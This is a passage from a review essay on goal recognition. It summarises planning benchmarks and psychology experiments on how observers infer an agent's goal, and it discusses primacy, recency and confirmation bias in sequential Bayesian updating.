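People are not efficient enough for these assumptions to be safe. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024), 200 online workers navigated 6-by-6 grids to assigned goals. A model that assumed people took a shortest path predicted 71 per cent of the moves in the test data, while a neural network trained on other workers' moves predicted 84 per cent. Some of the gap may come from people who were efficient but took a different shortest path from the one the model picked.

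Kasumba and colleagues then used the trained network to redesign 30 grids, with up to 20 changes to each, and recruited 200 workers for a second experiment. Workers with different goals shared fewer opening moves on these grids than on the originals. A Bayesian observer given only the first part of each worker's moves also inferred the goals more accurately. So the design method can work on real people if the designer has a realistic model of how they move.

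### Accuracy by share of the plan observed

The landmark method scores each goal by how many of its unavoidable steps the agent has completed, and its accuracy varies considerably between domains. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* uses it as a baseline in four standard planning domains. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal had the top score or tied for it. Usually only one goal had the top score.

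| Share of actions observed | All four domains | Campus | Blocks World | Driverlog | Dock-Worker Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 86.7 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 38.1 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 86.7 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 64.3 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 93.3 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 72.6 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 100 | 83.7 | 92.9 | 90.5 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 |

In Campus, a single observed action was enough for 86.7 per cent accuracy, but there were only two candidate goals, so random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. In Dock-Worker Robots, the method found the goal in only 38.1 per cent of problems after observing 10 per cent of a plan, which came to nearly six actions. The result for Blocks World is better than it looks, because the observer had seen fewer than two actions on average and had about 20 candidate goals to choose from.

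As in Ramírez and Geffner's tests, the observed actions were sampled at random from the whole plan, so these figures do not measure how early the method succeeds.

### Opening actions in two domains

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* gives better evidence about timing, because in its main tests the observer sees the opening actions of each plan, in order and with no gaps. In the Kitchen domain, an agent prepares a meal from 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. The observer has to identify the whole menu from more than 1,000 possibilities, many of which begin with the same actions.

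The recogniser shortlists up to five menus that fit the observations and ranks them by probability, accounting for the different ways to split each task into steps and order those steps. The researchers compared it with an older recogniser that returns a single menu and no probabilities. The figures are percentages of problems in which the true menu was among the guesses.

| Share of plan seen | New recogniser, best guess | New recogniser, best three | Older recogniser, one guess |
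|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5 | 19.8 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 44.0 | 71.8 | 32.6 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 97.4 | 80.9 |
| 80% | 80.3 | 96.3 | 91.5 |

With one guess each, the new recogniser did better early and the older one did better late. The test plans came from planners that minimise cost, which suits the older recogniser because it favours low-cost plans. The shortlist also limited the new recogniser. With 20 per cent of the plan observed, the shortlist included the true menu in only 22.3 per cent of problems, so even a perfect ranking could not have scored higher.

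The other domain, Monroe, is a standard benchmark with plans that average 9.6 actions. The new recogniser's top three guesses included the true goal in 65 per cent of problems after 10 per cent of the plan, or about one action. This rose to 90 per cent after about two actions and 100 per cent after about three. The older recogniser scored 30, 65 and 100 per cent at the same points, but it had only one guess. The researchers left out problems that took too long to solve, so the results may not hold for the hardest cases. They say recognition was fast because most goals in Monroe diverge after a few actions.

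After 20 per cent of the plan, accuracy depended far more on the domain than on which of the two recognisers was used. The same recogniser had the true goal among its best three guesses in 90 per cent of Monroe problems but only 19.8 per cent of Kitchen problems. In Kitchen, replacing the older recogniser with the new one raised the accuracy of a single guess by 4.5 percentage points.

### One goal, several plans

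Accuracy can also depend on which plan the agent follows, but goal recognition benchmarks usually contain plans from only a few similar planners. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* tests the landmark recogniser on five different plans for each goal, with some of the actions hidden. In one block-stacking problem with four candidate goals and half of the actions visible, the recogniser found the right goal for only one of the five plans.

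The researchers then counted a goal as recognised only if the recogniser succeeded on a required share of the plans for that goal. The table shows how the positive predictive value, the share of returned goals that are correct, changed as they raised this requirement from its most lenient setting to success on all five plans.

| Share of actions visible | Most lenient requirement | All five plans |
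|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 13 |
| 50% | 91 | 54 |
| 100% | 95 | 93 |

They also report accuracy, which here counts every wrong goal that the recogniser leaves out as a correct answer. With 10 per cent of the actions visible, accuracy fell from 95 to 76 per cent as the requirement rose. On the older benchmark it was 85 per cent.

Planner bias does not explain the whole drop. Any imperfect recogniser is less likely to succeed on all five plans than on one. With an independent 80 per cent chance of success on each plan, it would succeed on all five only 33 per cent of the time. The researchers also hid actions at random, so the five versions differed in which actions remained visible as well as in the plan. When the recogniser saw every action, switching plans made almost no difference. But the results do show that success on one plan is weak evidence of success on another plan for the same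 goal when few actions are visible.

The grid has the same problem. If every agent in a benchmark went up before going right, the results would suggest that observers can identify A after three moves. If the agents went right first, identification would take seven moves.

### When early actions carry most of the information

Early actions are informative if they include one that the rival goals do not require. Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, used a benchmark of 15,002 episodes built from recorded human actions. Scrambling the order of the actions affected how well the model recognised a person's overall intention no more than retraining it from a different random starting point. Order mattered much more for predicting the next action. Knowing the previous action raised the chance that the model's five guesses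 included the next one by 38.7 percentage points. Episodes assembled for a benchmark may have a looser order than everyday behaviour, but the result suggests that an observer can infer a goal mainly from which actions a person takes. The cost comparison on the grid also ignores order.

How early an observer can identify the goal therefore depends on when the agent takes a distinctive action. With the six barriers in place, the first of an efficient agent's ten moves identifies its goal. On the open grid, an agent can delay the distinctive move until its seventh move. In an airport where every passenger has to go through the same security hall, staff learn nothing about a passenger's gate from the walk to the hall.

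Before the agent sets off, an observer can work out where the routes to the possible goals divide. If the observer is confident about the goal before the agent reaches that point, that confidence must come from priors or from knowledge of how the agent chooses between equally good routes.

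## How do people infer a goal from someone's actions?

People often favour one goal before the routes to the possible goals divide, and even before anyone has moved. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box through a small maze to a marked square. They recruited 100 people online and kept 95. The participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of which were impossible. They then saw the same maps with two marked squares and judged which square another player was aiming for, on a six-point scale from "very confident B" to "very confident A". The researchers converted these answers to probabilities.

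In 20 of these problems, the participants saw only the map. When one goal was reachable and the other was not, they chose the reachable one 61 per cent of the time. On maps with one easy goal, they tended to choose it whether the other goal was hard or impossible. They seem to prefer easy goals in general and to treat an impossible goal as a very hard one.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced these judgements with a simple prior. Each goal gets a difficulty score s, which is 5 plus the number of moves in its shortest solution, and an impossible goal counts as 26 moves away. Then

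P(A) = s_B / (s_A + s_B).

If A is 5 moves away and B is 15, the scores are 10 and 20, and A gets a probability of two thirds. Across the 20 maps, this prior correlated at 0.91 with the average judgement. Most recognition programs use equal priors, so they differ from a human observer before the first move.

### What one move is worth

In the other problems, participants saw three moves, but the first two were forced, so only the third could reveal anything about the player's goal. On maps where that move pointed to one of the goals, it influenced people's judgements more than anything else did. Average confidence that the player was pursuing the solvable goal was 0.56 before the move. It rose to 0.81 when the player moved towards that goal and fell to 0.24 when the player moved towards the impossible one. After an informative move, people accepted that the player might be pursuing an impossible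 goal, and solvability made no measurable difference to their judgements.

These shifts are, if anything, too small. When the participants played the same maps themselves, 88 per cent of them made the move that fitted their goal. An observer who used that figure in Bayes' rule would go from 0.56 to about 0.90 after one move and to about 0.15 after the other. Averaging may explain some of the shortfall, since a few people who misread a map will pull the mean towards the middle.

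Thinking time had a smaller effect. On maps with an easy goal and a hard one, people's confidence in the easy goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 if the player made the third move quickly, but only to 0.75 after a long pause. On other maps, where one goal had two good routes and the other had only one, people hardly used the length of the pause. Their confidence in the single-route goal was 0.58 after a short pause and 0.56 after a long one, even though a long pause should suggest that the player was choosing between routes.

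Zhang and colleagues then compared Bayesian models that combined different priors and likelihoods. The best one used the difficulty prior and a simulated player who plans only part of the way ahead. Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood, which relies on optimal plans, fitted much worse. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had designed many of the maps so that optimal planning could not distinguish between the goals. Changing the likelihood affected the fit far more than changing the prior, and adding thinking times did not improve the overall fit.

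People also seem to use knowledge that a count of moves leaves out, such as how objects fall. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to infer goals and actions in scenes where someone builds a structure from blocks. Their model simulates the builder's hands and how blocks fall when the builder removes their support. It matched people's judgements better than a standard robotics planner that simulates hands but not gravity.

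### Do people use the whole path?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, looked at longer paths. They asked 16 people to watch a dot move through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, with a gap in some mazes. Each animation stopped before the dot reached a goal. The participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". Another 16 people saw a whole path, then judged which goal the agent had in mind at some earlier point.

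The researchers compared the ratings with the predictions of inverse planning under three assumptions about the agent, and with those of a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move. The table gives the correlation of each with the average ratings.

| Model of the agent | Judged during the path | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
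| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb does almost as well as the best model because the latest move and the whole path usually suggest the same goal. Their predictions differ in a few clips. In one, the dot moved round a wall instead of through a gap in it, which suggested A because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The next moves suited A and B equally, and the rule of thumb gave the two goals similar ratings. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they were still taking the detour into account. But when the dot turned towards B one step later, people switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

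The cost comparison fails in the same way when an agent on the small grid turns back one step short of A. Human observers allow for a change of mind, and they seem to consider it quite likely. In the model that best fitted their judgments during the path, the agent had a 25 per cent chance of reconsidering its goal after every move. The chance of four moves without reconsidering is about a third, so older evidence quickly loses weight.

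This experiment is weaker evidence about step-by-step updating than it appears. Each judgement came after a separate clip, the participants saw all the shortest clips first, and the dot left a visible trail, so nobody had to remember the early moves or revise an answer they had just given. The paper's third experiment is a closer test. Its 23 participants watched the same agent make up to four trips, and after each one they rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. When the agent kept going out of its way to pass through the same spot, people gradually concluded that it meant to visit that spot. A model that allows for such stops closely matched this gradual change, with a correlation of 0.96. But the earlier trips stayed on the screen, so participants still didn't have to remember them.

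Two years later, in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), the same researchers had 17 people watch a student cross a campus in search of lunch. Participants rated how much the student liked each of three food trucks, and what the student had expected to find in a parking spot hidden behind a building. Many participants found the questions confusing when asked halfway along the path, so the researchers analysed only the 54 of 78 trials in which judgements were made at the end. The model's correlation with the average judgements of the 16 people in the analysis was 0.90 for the student's desires and 0.76 for the student's beliefs.

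The 2011 results show that people can infer a goal that is absent from the scene, but not whether they update their inference at each step. When the student walks past the Korean truck, finds the Lebanese truck behind the building and goes back to the Korean one, people conclude that the student was hoping for the Mexican truck, which is not there that day.

### Judging while the action unfolds

In some newer experiments, an animation pauses while participants make a judgement, then continues from the same point. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, with an agent that tries to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. At each pause, participants selected the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the agent's goal.

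In one experiment, people judged which gem an agent wanted as it used keys to open doors. In one sequence, the agent used a key on the first door to the red gem without first collecting enough keys, and got stuck at the second door. People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though the agent could no longer reach it. An inverse-planning model that did not allow for bad planning shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still get without a key. A model that allowed for short-sighted plans and slips had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people over 16 sequences. In a second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five listed words. When it spelled "paer", they settled on "pear" and kept that answer while the agent corrected the mistake.

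Observers who are given a list of three gems or five words don't have to think of possible goals themselves. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, gave participants no such list. They showed 100 people similar block-stacking sequences and let them type in any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. At every pause, participants could add guesses or delete old ones. A program that considered every possible word had between 145 and 807 to evaluate, depending on the sequence.

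People's first guesses tended to be words that completed the first few letters stacked, while the exhaustive program was still very uncertain. They were good at dropping guesses that no longer made sense as plans. When the agent put M on top of F, for instance, they saw that "make" and "fake" had become less likely than "take", because putting M there helped with neither. They had more trouble when the opening moves suggested the wrong word. In one such sequence, they still gave "atom" and "custom" a lot of weight after eight steps, although the early moves had only prepared for a different word.

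The model that came closest to the human guesses keeps only two candidate words. After each move, it generates new words from the visible letters, checks how well a plan for each word explains all the agent's actions so far, and cuts the list back to two. Its overlap with people's guesses was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 for the exhaustive program. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so the model leaves much of the pattern in people's guesses unexplained.

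The way the researchers paid people may partly explain the short lists. A correct word earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, so a single best guess paid more on average than a longer list. The researchers also excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because the participants had never changed their guesses or had only added to them. They attributed this to a failure to follow the instructions, but people who were unable to give up a first guess would respond the same way. The published results may therefore understate how strongly people hold on to their first guesses.

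### Hasty observers

Vered, Kaminka and Biham (2016) make the strongest claim that people commit too early, in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*. They gave people the same problems as their program, which ranks goals by a ratio of costs. In the navigation task, 19 people followed an object through a three-dimensional space with six possible destinations. After each observation, they ranked the destinations and ruled out any they thought were no longer possible.

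People settled on the right answer earlier than the program for two of the destinations. They did worse on two others, one in mid-air between the two floors and one on the far floor. Participants repeatedly ignored these two in their rankings, although both were displayed throughout. Vered and colleagues suspect that people bring their own ideas of what counts as a goal.

In the drawing task, 20 people saw 18 hand-drawn shapes, from triangles to octagons, appear one edge at a time. They did about as well as the program except on triangles, where they did much better, often naming the shape after a single edge. But a single edge fits all six shapes equally well, so an observer who always guesses "triangle" first will do very well on triangles and poorly on the other shapes. Vered and colleagues report roughly this behavior, saying that people made more errors because they committed early and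 ruled out the correct shape. The researchers say they omitted the error analysis behind this claim for lack of space, so readers can't tell how often this happened or how much it affected people's accuracy.

The ranking task may also exaggerate how hastily participants judge. A participant who has no idea of the answer must still rank some shape first, and "triangle" is the obvious choice if they list shapes by number of sides. Ruling out the correct shape is much better evidence of haste, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

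Detours also worsened people's performance more than the program's. Each destination in the navigation task had one efficient path and one longer path that passed close to other destinations. On the longer paths, people got worse by more than the program did for five of the six destinations, both in how early they settled on the right answer and in how often they ranked it first. The program sometimes improved. Vered and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely heavily on the assumption that the agent is efficient. The maze experiment suggests another possibility, which is that people may expect the agent to change its mind and so switch to each destination it approaches, while the program always scores the path as a whole.

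### Near-Bayesian or hasty?

The length of the sequence explains only part of the conflict. In the Sokoban study, people gave one answer after one informative move, so they had no earlier guess to cling to. But the gem sequences were much longer, and people made a judgement at every pause, yet their average answers still followed a Bayesian model closely.

The response format probably matters more. Baker and colleagues let people rate goals as equally likely, and Alanqary and colleagues let them select several. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) gave participants a button marked "All Equally Likely". *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) used sliders in an early five-person pilot of the gem task. Ranking goals turns even a slight preference into a clear first place, and ruling a goal out reduces a small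 probability to zero. None of these studies compared two formats on the same sequence, so the size of the effect is unknown.

How well people infer a goal also depends on the task. They revise their guess well when a move clearly counts against it, as when the dot turns towards B. They look hasty when the evidence favours no goal, as with the single edge, or when there are too many possible goals to keep in mind.

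Another part of the answer is that Bayesian models closely fit people's average judgments. Suppose 60 of 100 observers are certain that the goal is A and the other 40 are certain that it is B. The average probability for A is 0.6, which a careful Bayesian might well report, even though every observer is certain. The block-stacking results suggest a similar pattern. People's guesses differed from one another about as much as they would if each person were tracking two words, whereas exact Bayesian inference would give everyone the same answer. A group can therefore be close to Bayesian on average while each member commits too soon, so a close fit to the average doesn't mean that a security guard watching a screen alone will be close to Bayesian.

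## Should early evidence count for more than later evidence, and when does it?

An observer who settles on a goal early gives the first observations more influence than the later ones. Psychologists call this primacy. The opposite tendency, recency, is giving the latest evidence too much influence. Both are errors under Bayes' rule, because evidence should count the same whenever the observer learns it.

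### Why the order of learning drops out

The chain rule of probability splits the likelihood of two observations in either direction:

P(o₁, o₂ | G) = P(o₁ | G) × P(o₂ | o₁, G) = P(o₂ | G) × P(o₁ | o₂, G).

An observer who learns o₁ first multiplies the prior by P(o₁ | G), then uses the result as the new prior and multiplies it by P(o₂ | o₁, G). An observer who learns o₂ first multiplies by P(o₂ | G) and then by P(o₁ | o₂, G), and one who learns both at once multiplies by P(o₁, o₂ | G). The products are equal for every goal, so all three observers reach the same posterior. The same argument applies to any number of observations in any grouping. Benjamin (2018) notes in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review of decades of experiments, that grouping matters once an observer updates in a biased way.

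Suppose the agent on the grid goes up two and then right four, choosing at random between equally good moves. One camera films the first two moves and another films the last four, and both record the time. If the first camera's report arrives first, the probability of B stays at 0.50, because an agent heading for either goal would start that way a quarter of the time. The second report then raises it to 0.94. If the reports arrive in the reverse order, the probability of B rises to 0.95 and then falls to 0.94. It falls because an efficient agent heading for A could make those last four moves only after going up twice, while one heading for B could have started in other ways. So the effect of a report depends on what the observer already knows, but the final probability does not depend on the order in which the reports arrive.

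The order in which the agent acts does matter. If the agent goes right four and then up two, it reaches the same cell, but the probability of B is 0.20 instead of 0.94. An observer who receives the reports late or scrambled can still use this order if the reports carry time stamps.

Early actions may deserve more weight, but only when they carry more information. On the grid with six barriers, an efficient agent's first move identifies its goal, and would do so equally well if the observer learned of that move last. A program that updates its prior after each move and then weighs the whole sequence again also favours early actions, but only because it counts them more than once.

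Later actions deserve more weight if the agent may have changed its goal. Suppose there are two goals, and after each move the agent has a 25 per cent chance of dropping its goal and picking one of the two at random. An observer who is 90 per cent sure of A should be only 63 per cent sure after four more moves that favour neither goal. People seem to adapt to conditions like these. *Learning Myopia*, on how people learn categories, cites experiments from 1960 in which how strongly recent outcomes influenced people changed when the researchers made successive outcomes depend on each other.

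### An observer who misreads contrary evidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) uses a model of confirmation bias to explain how early evidence can count for more than later evidence, even when the observer otherwise follows Bayes' rule. The observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses and receives independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ, which is more than a half. The observer reads a signal correctly if it agrees with their current belief or if they currently consider the hypotheses equally likely. If a signal contradicts their current belief, they unknowingly misread it as support with probability q.

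Suppose θ is 0.75, so that each signal multiplies the odds by three, and the observer receives two signals for A followed by two for B. An unbiased observer ends where they began, with a probability of 0.5 for A. With q = 0.5, the biased observer has a three in four chance of misreading at least one of the last two signals, which leaves them at least 90 per cent sure of A. If the signals for B come first, the same observer has the same chance of ending up at least 90 per cent sure of B.

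More evidence will not necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose B is true but the observer currently believes A. The next signal points to A with probability 1 − θ, and the observer reads it correctly. It points to B with probability θ, and the observer misreads it as support for A with probability q. The total chance that the observer perceives support for A is

(1 − θ) + qθ.

If this is more than a half, the wrong belief tends to grow stronger as signals come in. Rearranging the inequality gives the threshold:

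q > 1 − 1/(2θ).

For θ = 0.75, the threshold for q is one third, as in Rabin and Schrag's proof. At or below it, the observer eventually abandons any wrong belief and becomes certain of the truth. Above it, the observer has some chance of becoming permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis. When q = 0.5, that chance is 13 per cent.

Weak evidence makes the problem worse. When θ is 0.6, an observer who misreads only one contrary signal in six is at the threshold, and with q = 0.5 the chance of permanent error rises to 34 per cent, compared with only 2 per cent when θ is 0.9. A wrong starting belief also makes permanent error more likely. If the observer begins 60 per cent sure of the wrong hypothesis, misreads a third of contrary signals and receives signals that are only 55 per cent accurate, the chance of never correcting the mistake is nearly 80 per cent. Many of an agent's moves are weak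 evidence like this, because they are only slightly more likely under one goal than another.

The bias also affects how much others should trust the observer. On average, a biased observer is more confident than the evidence warrants, but is still right more often than not. Someone who has only just changed their mind is probably underconfident, because until recently they were misreading evidence for their new belief. In extreme cases, an outsider should believe the opposite of what the observer believes. For example, if θ is 0.75, q is 0.95, and the observer has perceived four signals for A and three for B, the observer believes the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of A. But many of the apparent signals for A are probably misread signals for B, and the true odds are 0.63 to 1. With so strong a bias, the chance that the observer's signals are mixed enough to make the outsider disagree is only about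 0.5%.

### Do people misread evidence in this way?

Rabin and Schrag made several simplifying assumptions, including that q stays fixed as the observer's confidence grows. They drew on experiments in which people interpreted ambiguous material to suit a belief they already held. For example, Darley and Gross (1983) had students estimate a nine-year-old girl's reading level after seeing her in either a wealthy or a poor neighbourhood. The average estimates were grade 4.29 for the wealthy neighbourhood and 3.90 for the poor one. Other students also watched her answer questions with mixed success. They all saw the same answers, but their average estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71. The researchers had given the students their first impressions, so a difference between two kinds of people can't explain the result.

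In an older experiment by Bruner and Potter, which comes closer to goal recognition, about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one. Those who started with the blurrier picture saw more, but they also had time to form a wrong guess. Rabin and Schrag point out that people may have stopped paying attention once they had a guess, rather than misreading what they saw.

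Experiments with coloured chips leave less room for interpretation. Participants see chips drawn from one of two bags with known proportions of each colour, and judge which bag they came from. Benjamin reports that Pitz, Downing and Reinhold (1967) found that after a single contrary chip, many people either did not change their estimate or changed it in the wrong direction, as Rabin and Schrag's model would predict. Later findings differ on how common the bias is. Of three sequential economics experiments that tested for it, only Charness and Dave (2017) found it. They also found that people overreacted to signals that confirmed their belief. The model cannot produce this overreaction because its observer always reads confirming signals correctly.

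Experiments with chips may understate the bias, because a chip's colour is harder to explain away than an agent's movement. An observer who believes the agent is heading for A can treat a step towards B as a way round an obstacle, and that explanation is sometimes right.

### Anchoring and adjustment

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) predicts both primacy and recency, depending on the task. A person starts from a current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence:

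Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R].

Here Sₖ₋₁, the anchor, is the belief before piece k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is how strongly the person thinks the new piece supports the hypothesis. R is the value that s(xₖ) is compared with, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When people judge whether each piece counts for or against a hypothesis, R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to 1. The weight is proportional to Sₖ₋₁ for evidence against the hypothesis and to 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for evidence in its favour. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the larger the anchor, the greater the impact of the same piece of contrary evidence.

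Suppose an observer assigns goal A a probability of 0.5, then sees one action that favours A and one that counts against it. The favourable action moves the belief 40 per cent of the way to 1, and the unfavourable one moves it 40 per cent of the way to 0. If the favourable action comes first, the belief rises to 0.70 and then drops to 0.42. If it comes last, the belief drops to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. In both cases the later action has more influence on the final belief. The gap between the two results is 0.16, the product of the two adjustments (0.4 × 0.4), and it is the same whatever the starting belief. Stronger conflicting evidence therefore produces a larger order effect.

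By contrast, when two actions both favour A, their order doesn't change the result. It is 0.82 if each closes 40 per cent of the distance, and 0.76 if one closes 40 per cent and the other 20. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, summarise the prediction as strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested this and found recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting pieces differed more in strength, as the formula implies.

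These predictions apply when people judge after every piece of evidence. When people judge only once, at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy if the task is short and simple. If the task is complex, they expected recency, because people find it hard to hold all the evidence in memory and instead adjust their belief piece by piece. These exceptions make the model difficult to refute, since a researcher who finds recency in a single final judgment can always call the task complex.

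### Judging step by step

Many experiments have found that people asked for a judgement after each piece of evidence give more weight to later evidence, even though they have a stated opinion to defend. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some participants judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four. The table gives the results for the people who judged piece by piece.

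| Evidence heard last | Average final probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| Prosecution | 0.67 |
| Defence | 0.48 |

Among those who judged each set as a whole, order made no reliable difference to the final probability or the verdict. This contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of recency in complex tasks. However, these participants also gave an answer halfway through, so the test is not quite a comparison with a single final judgement. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole, and the recency effect disappeared.

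Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Participants who judged piece by piece came fairly close to the result Bayes' rule gave when applied to these estimates and their previous belief. But if the strength of each piece is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order, so some of the order effect probably came from how strong participants thought each piece was, and not only from how they combined the pieces.

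People also give more weight to later evidence in other kinds of judgement. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants judged whether a plane was hostile or commercial from its route and its identification, shown one after the other. The order of the two cues still affected their beliefs after they had learned from many examples. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* describes a preregistered experiment designed to detect primacy when people combine a small first study with a larger one that contradicts it. Both undergraduates and academics gave more weight to the study they saw last. A failed replication reduced their trust in an effect more than a failed first experiment did.

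However, judging step by step does not always produce recency. Benjamin describes an experiment by Pitz (1969) in which people who judged after each chip, with their previous answer still on display, favoured what they already believed. The bias almost vanished when Pitz hid the previous answer or asked for a judgement only at the end. Pitz suspected that people did not like to report less confidence once they had committed themselves. But Beach and Wise (1969) found almost no difference between people who judged at every step and people who judged once.

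Legal studies conflict as well. Qiao and Lagnado list three from the early 1980s that found primacy and a longer series, from 1959 to 2022, that found recency. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* reports a similar mix of primacy, recency and no effect in earlier work on how people judge causes. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis that compares intelligence analysis with other kinds of judgement, concludes that its results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. According to the paper, order effects probably depend on the amount and type of information, whether people need to recall it, and whether they must account for their judgement.

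### Both effects at once

Some of the disagreement comes from the way researchers usually test for order effects. They show one group mostly evidence for A and then mostly evidence for B, and another group the reverse. Benjamin points out that this test reveals only whether early or late evidence gets more weight. If people give extra weight to both the beginning and the end, the two effects can cancel out and look like unbiased updating. Studies that compared early or late evidence with evidence in the middle have found both effects.

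Recency follows from base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to what they believed before the latest signal. A Bayesian adds up the signals in log odds. On the same scale, Benjamin's averages across economics experiments suggest that people count about 53 per cent of each new signal and carry over about 88 per cent of their previous belief. After ten signals, the first has been discounted nine times and keeps 0.88⁹, or about 32 per cent, of the weight of the last. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, found that people's beliefs over time matched a model of this kind. The same person can also have confirmation bias, which pushes the other way by making an early belief harder to overturn.

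More recent work has found both effects in the same data. *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity* (Yoo, Bahg and colleagues, 2025) reports them in judgements of what people see and of what they value. Professional stock analysts also give the most weight to their earliest and latest experiences of a firm, according to *First Impression Bias*. If a firm did well in the year before an analyst began to follow it, the analyst's later forecasts were too optimistic. Bad first impressions had larger and longer-lasting effects than good ones.

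People also differ widely in how much the order affects them. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) showed participants four signals in different orders and asked for their belief after each. In several sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted. Only a quarter to a third of the participants gave answers that depended on the order. When the conflicting signal came last, these participants' belief in the better-supported answer was 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when it came earlier, and they often switched to the less-supported answer. Most of the other participants showed no order effect.

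Sarnoff's results also count against the carry-over calculation as a description of what people do. That calculation assumes that a person's current belief sums up everything they have learned so far. To test this, Sarnoff gave the same people the same belief as a starting point, without the signals behind it, and then showed them one signal. Their answers were more extreme, by as much as 15 percentage points, when they had formed the starting belief themselves from a series of signals. They seemed to rejudge the whole series after each new signal. Benjamin had tentatively concluded that people update from one signal to the next, so how people combine a sequence of signals is still in dispute.

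### First impressions of a person

The best-known evidence for primacy comes from Asch (1946), who asked people to form an impression of someone from a list of adjectives. According to the Bonn Institute, one group read the words intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and another group read them in reverse. The people who read "intelligent" first described a much more likeable person.

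Later replication attempts suggest the effect exists but is small. Chartier and Fisher, in *Replicating Primacy Effects in Impression Formation*, describe Sullivan's 2019 replication as successful. FORRT's catalogue entry *Forming impressions of personality* quotes a finding of a small primacy effect, with no evidence for a pragmatic explanation. Such an explanation would be that readers expect a speaker to mention the most important traits first, so they treat the order itself as evidence. The catalogue also lists a failed replication by Nauts and colleagues (2014), but they tested whether words about warmth dominate an impression, not whether early words do.

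Reading a list of adjectives is a poor substitute for watching someone act, because the words are short and vague, and readers can adjust the meaning of "critical" to suit the words they have already seen. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) used judgements of people's actual behaviour in a series of situations. Its preregistered analyses found no primacy. Overall impressions were more closely related to judgements of the later situations, when observers knew the person better. This task is closer to goal recognition than reading Asch's lists, though observers judged what someone was like rather than what their goal was.

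### Keeping only a few guesses

Primacy can also arise without any misreading, when an observer can keep only a few possible goals in mind. A particle filter, a method from computer science, replaces a full set of probabilities with a limited number of guesses, or particles, and gives more of them to likelier goals. After each observation, the program weights the guesses by how well they fit it, then draws a new set in proportion to those weights. With thousands of particles, the result is close to exact Bayesian updating. Some cognitive scientists think people do something similar with very few particles.

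Suppose one move on the grid makes A 88 per cent likely. An observer with only two guesses, drawn at random in proportion to probability, has a 77 per cent chance (0.88²) of picking A both times. That observer has no guess for B, and no later move can raise B's probability, however strongly it points to B. The chance of losing B this way is 28 per cent with ten guesses and about three in a million with a hundred. Across many observers, the average share of guesses for A is still 88 per cent, so the average would not reveal that some observers had lost B.

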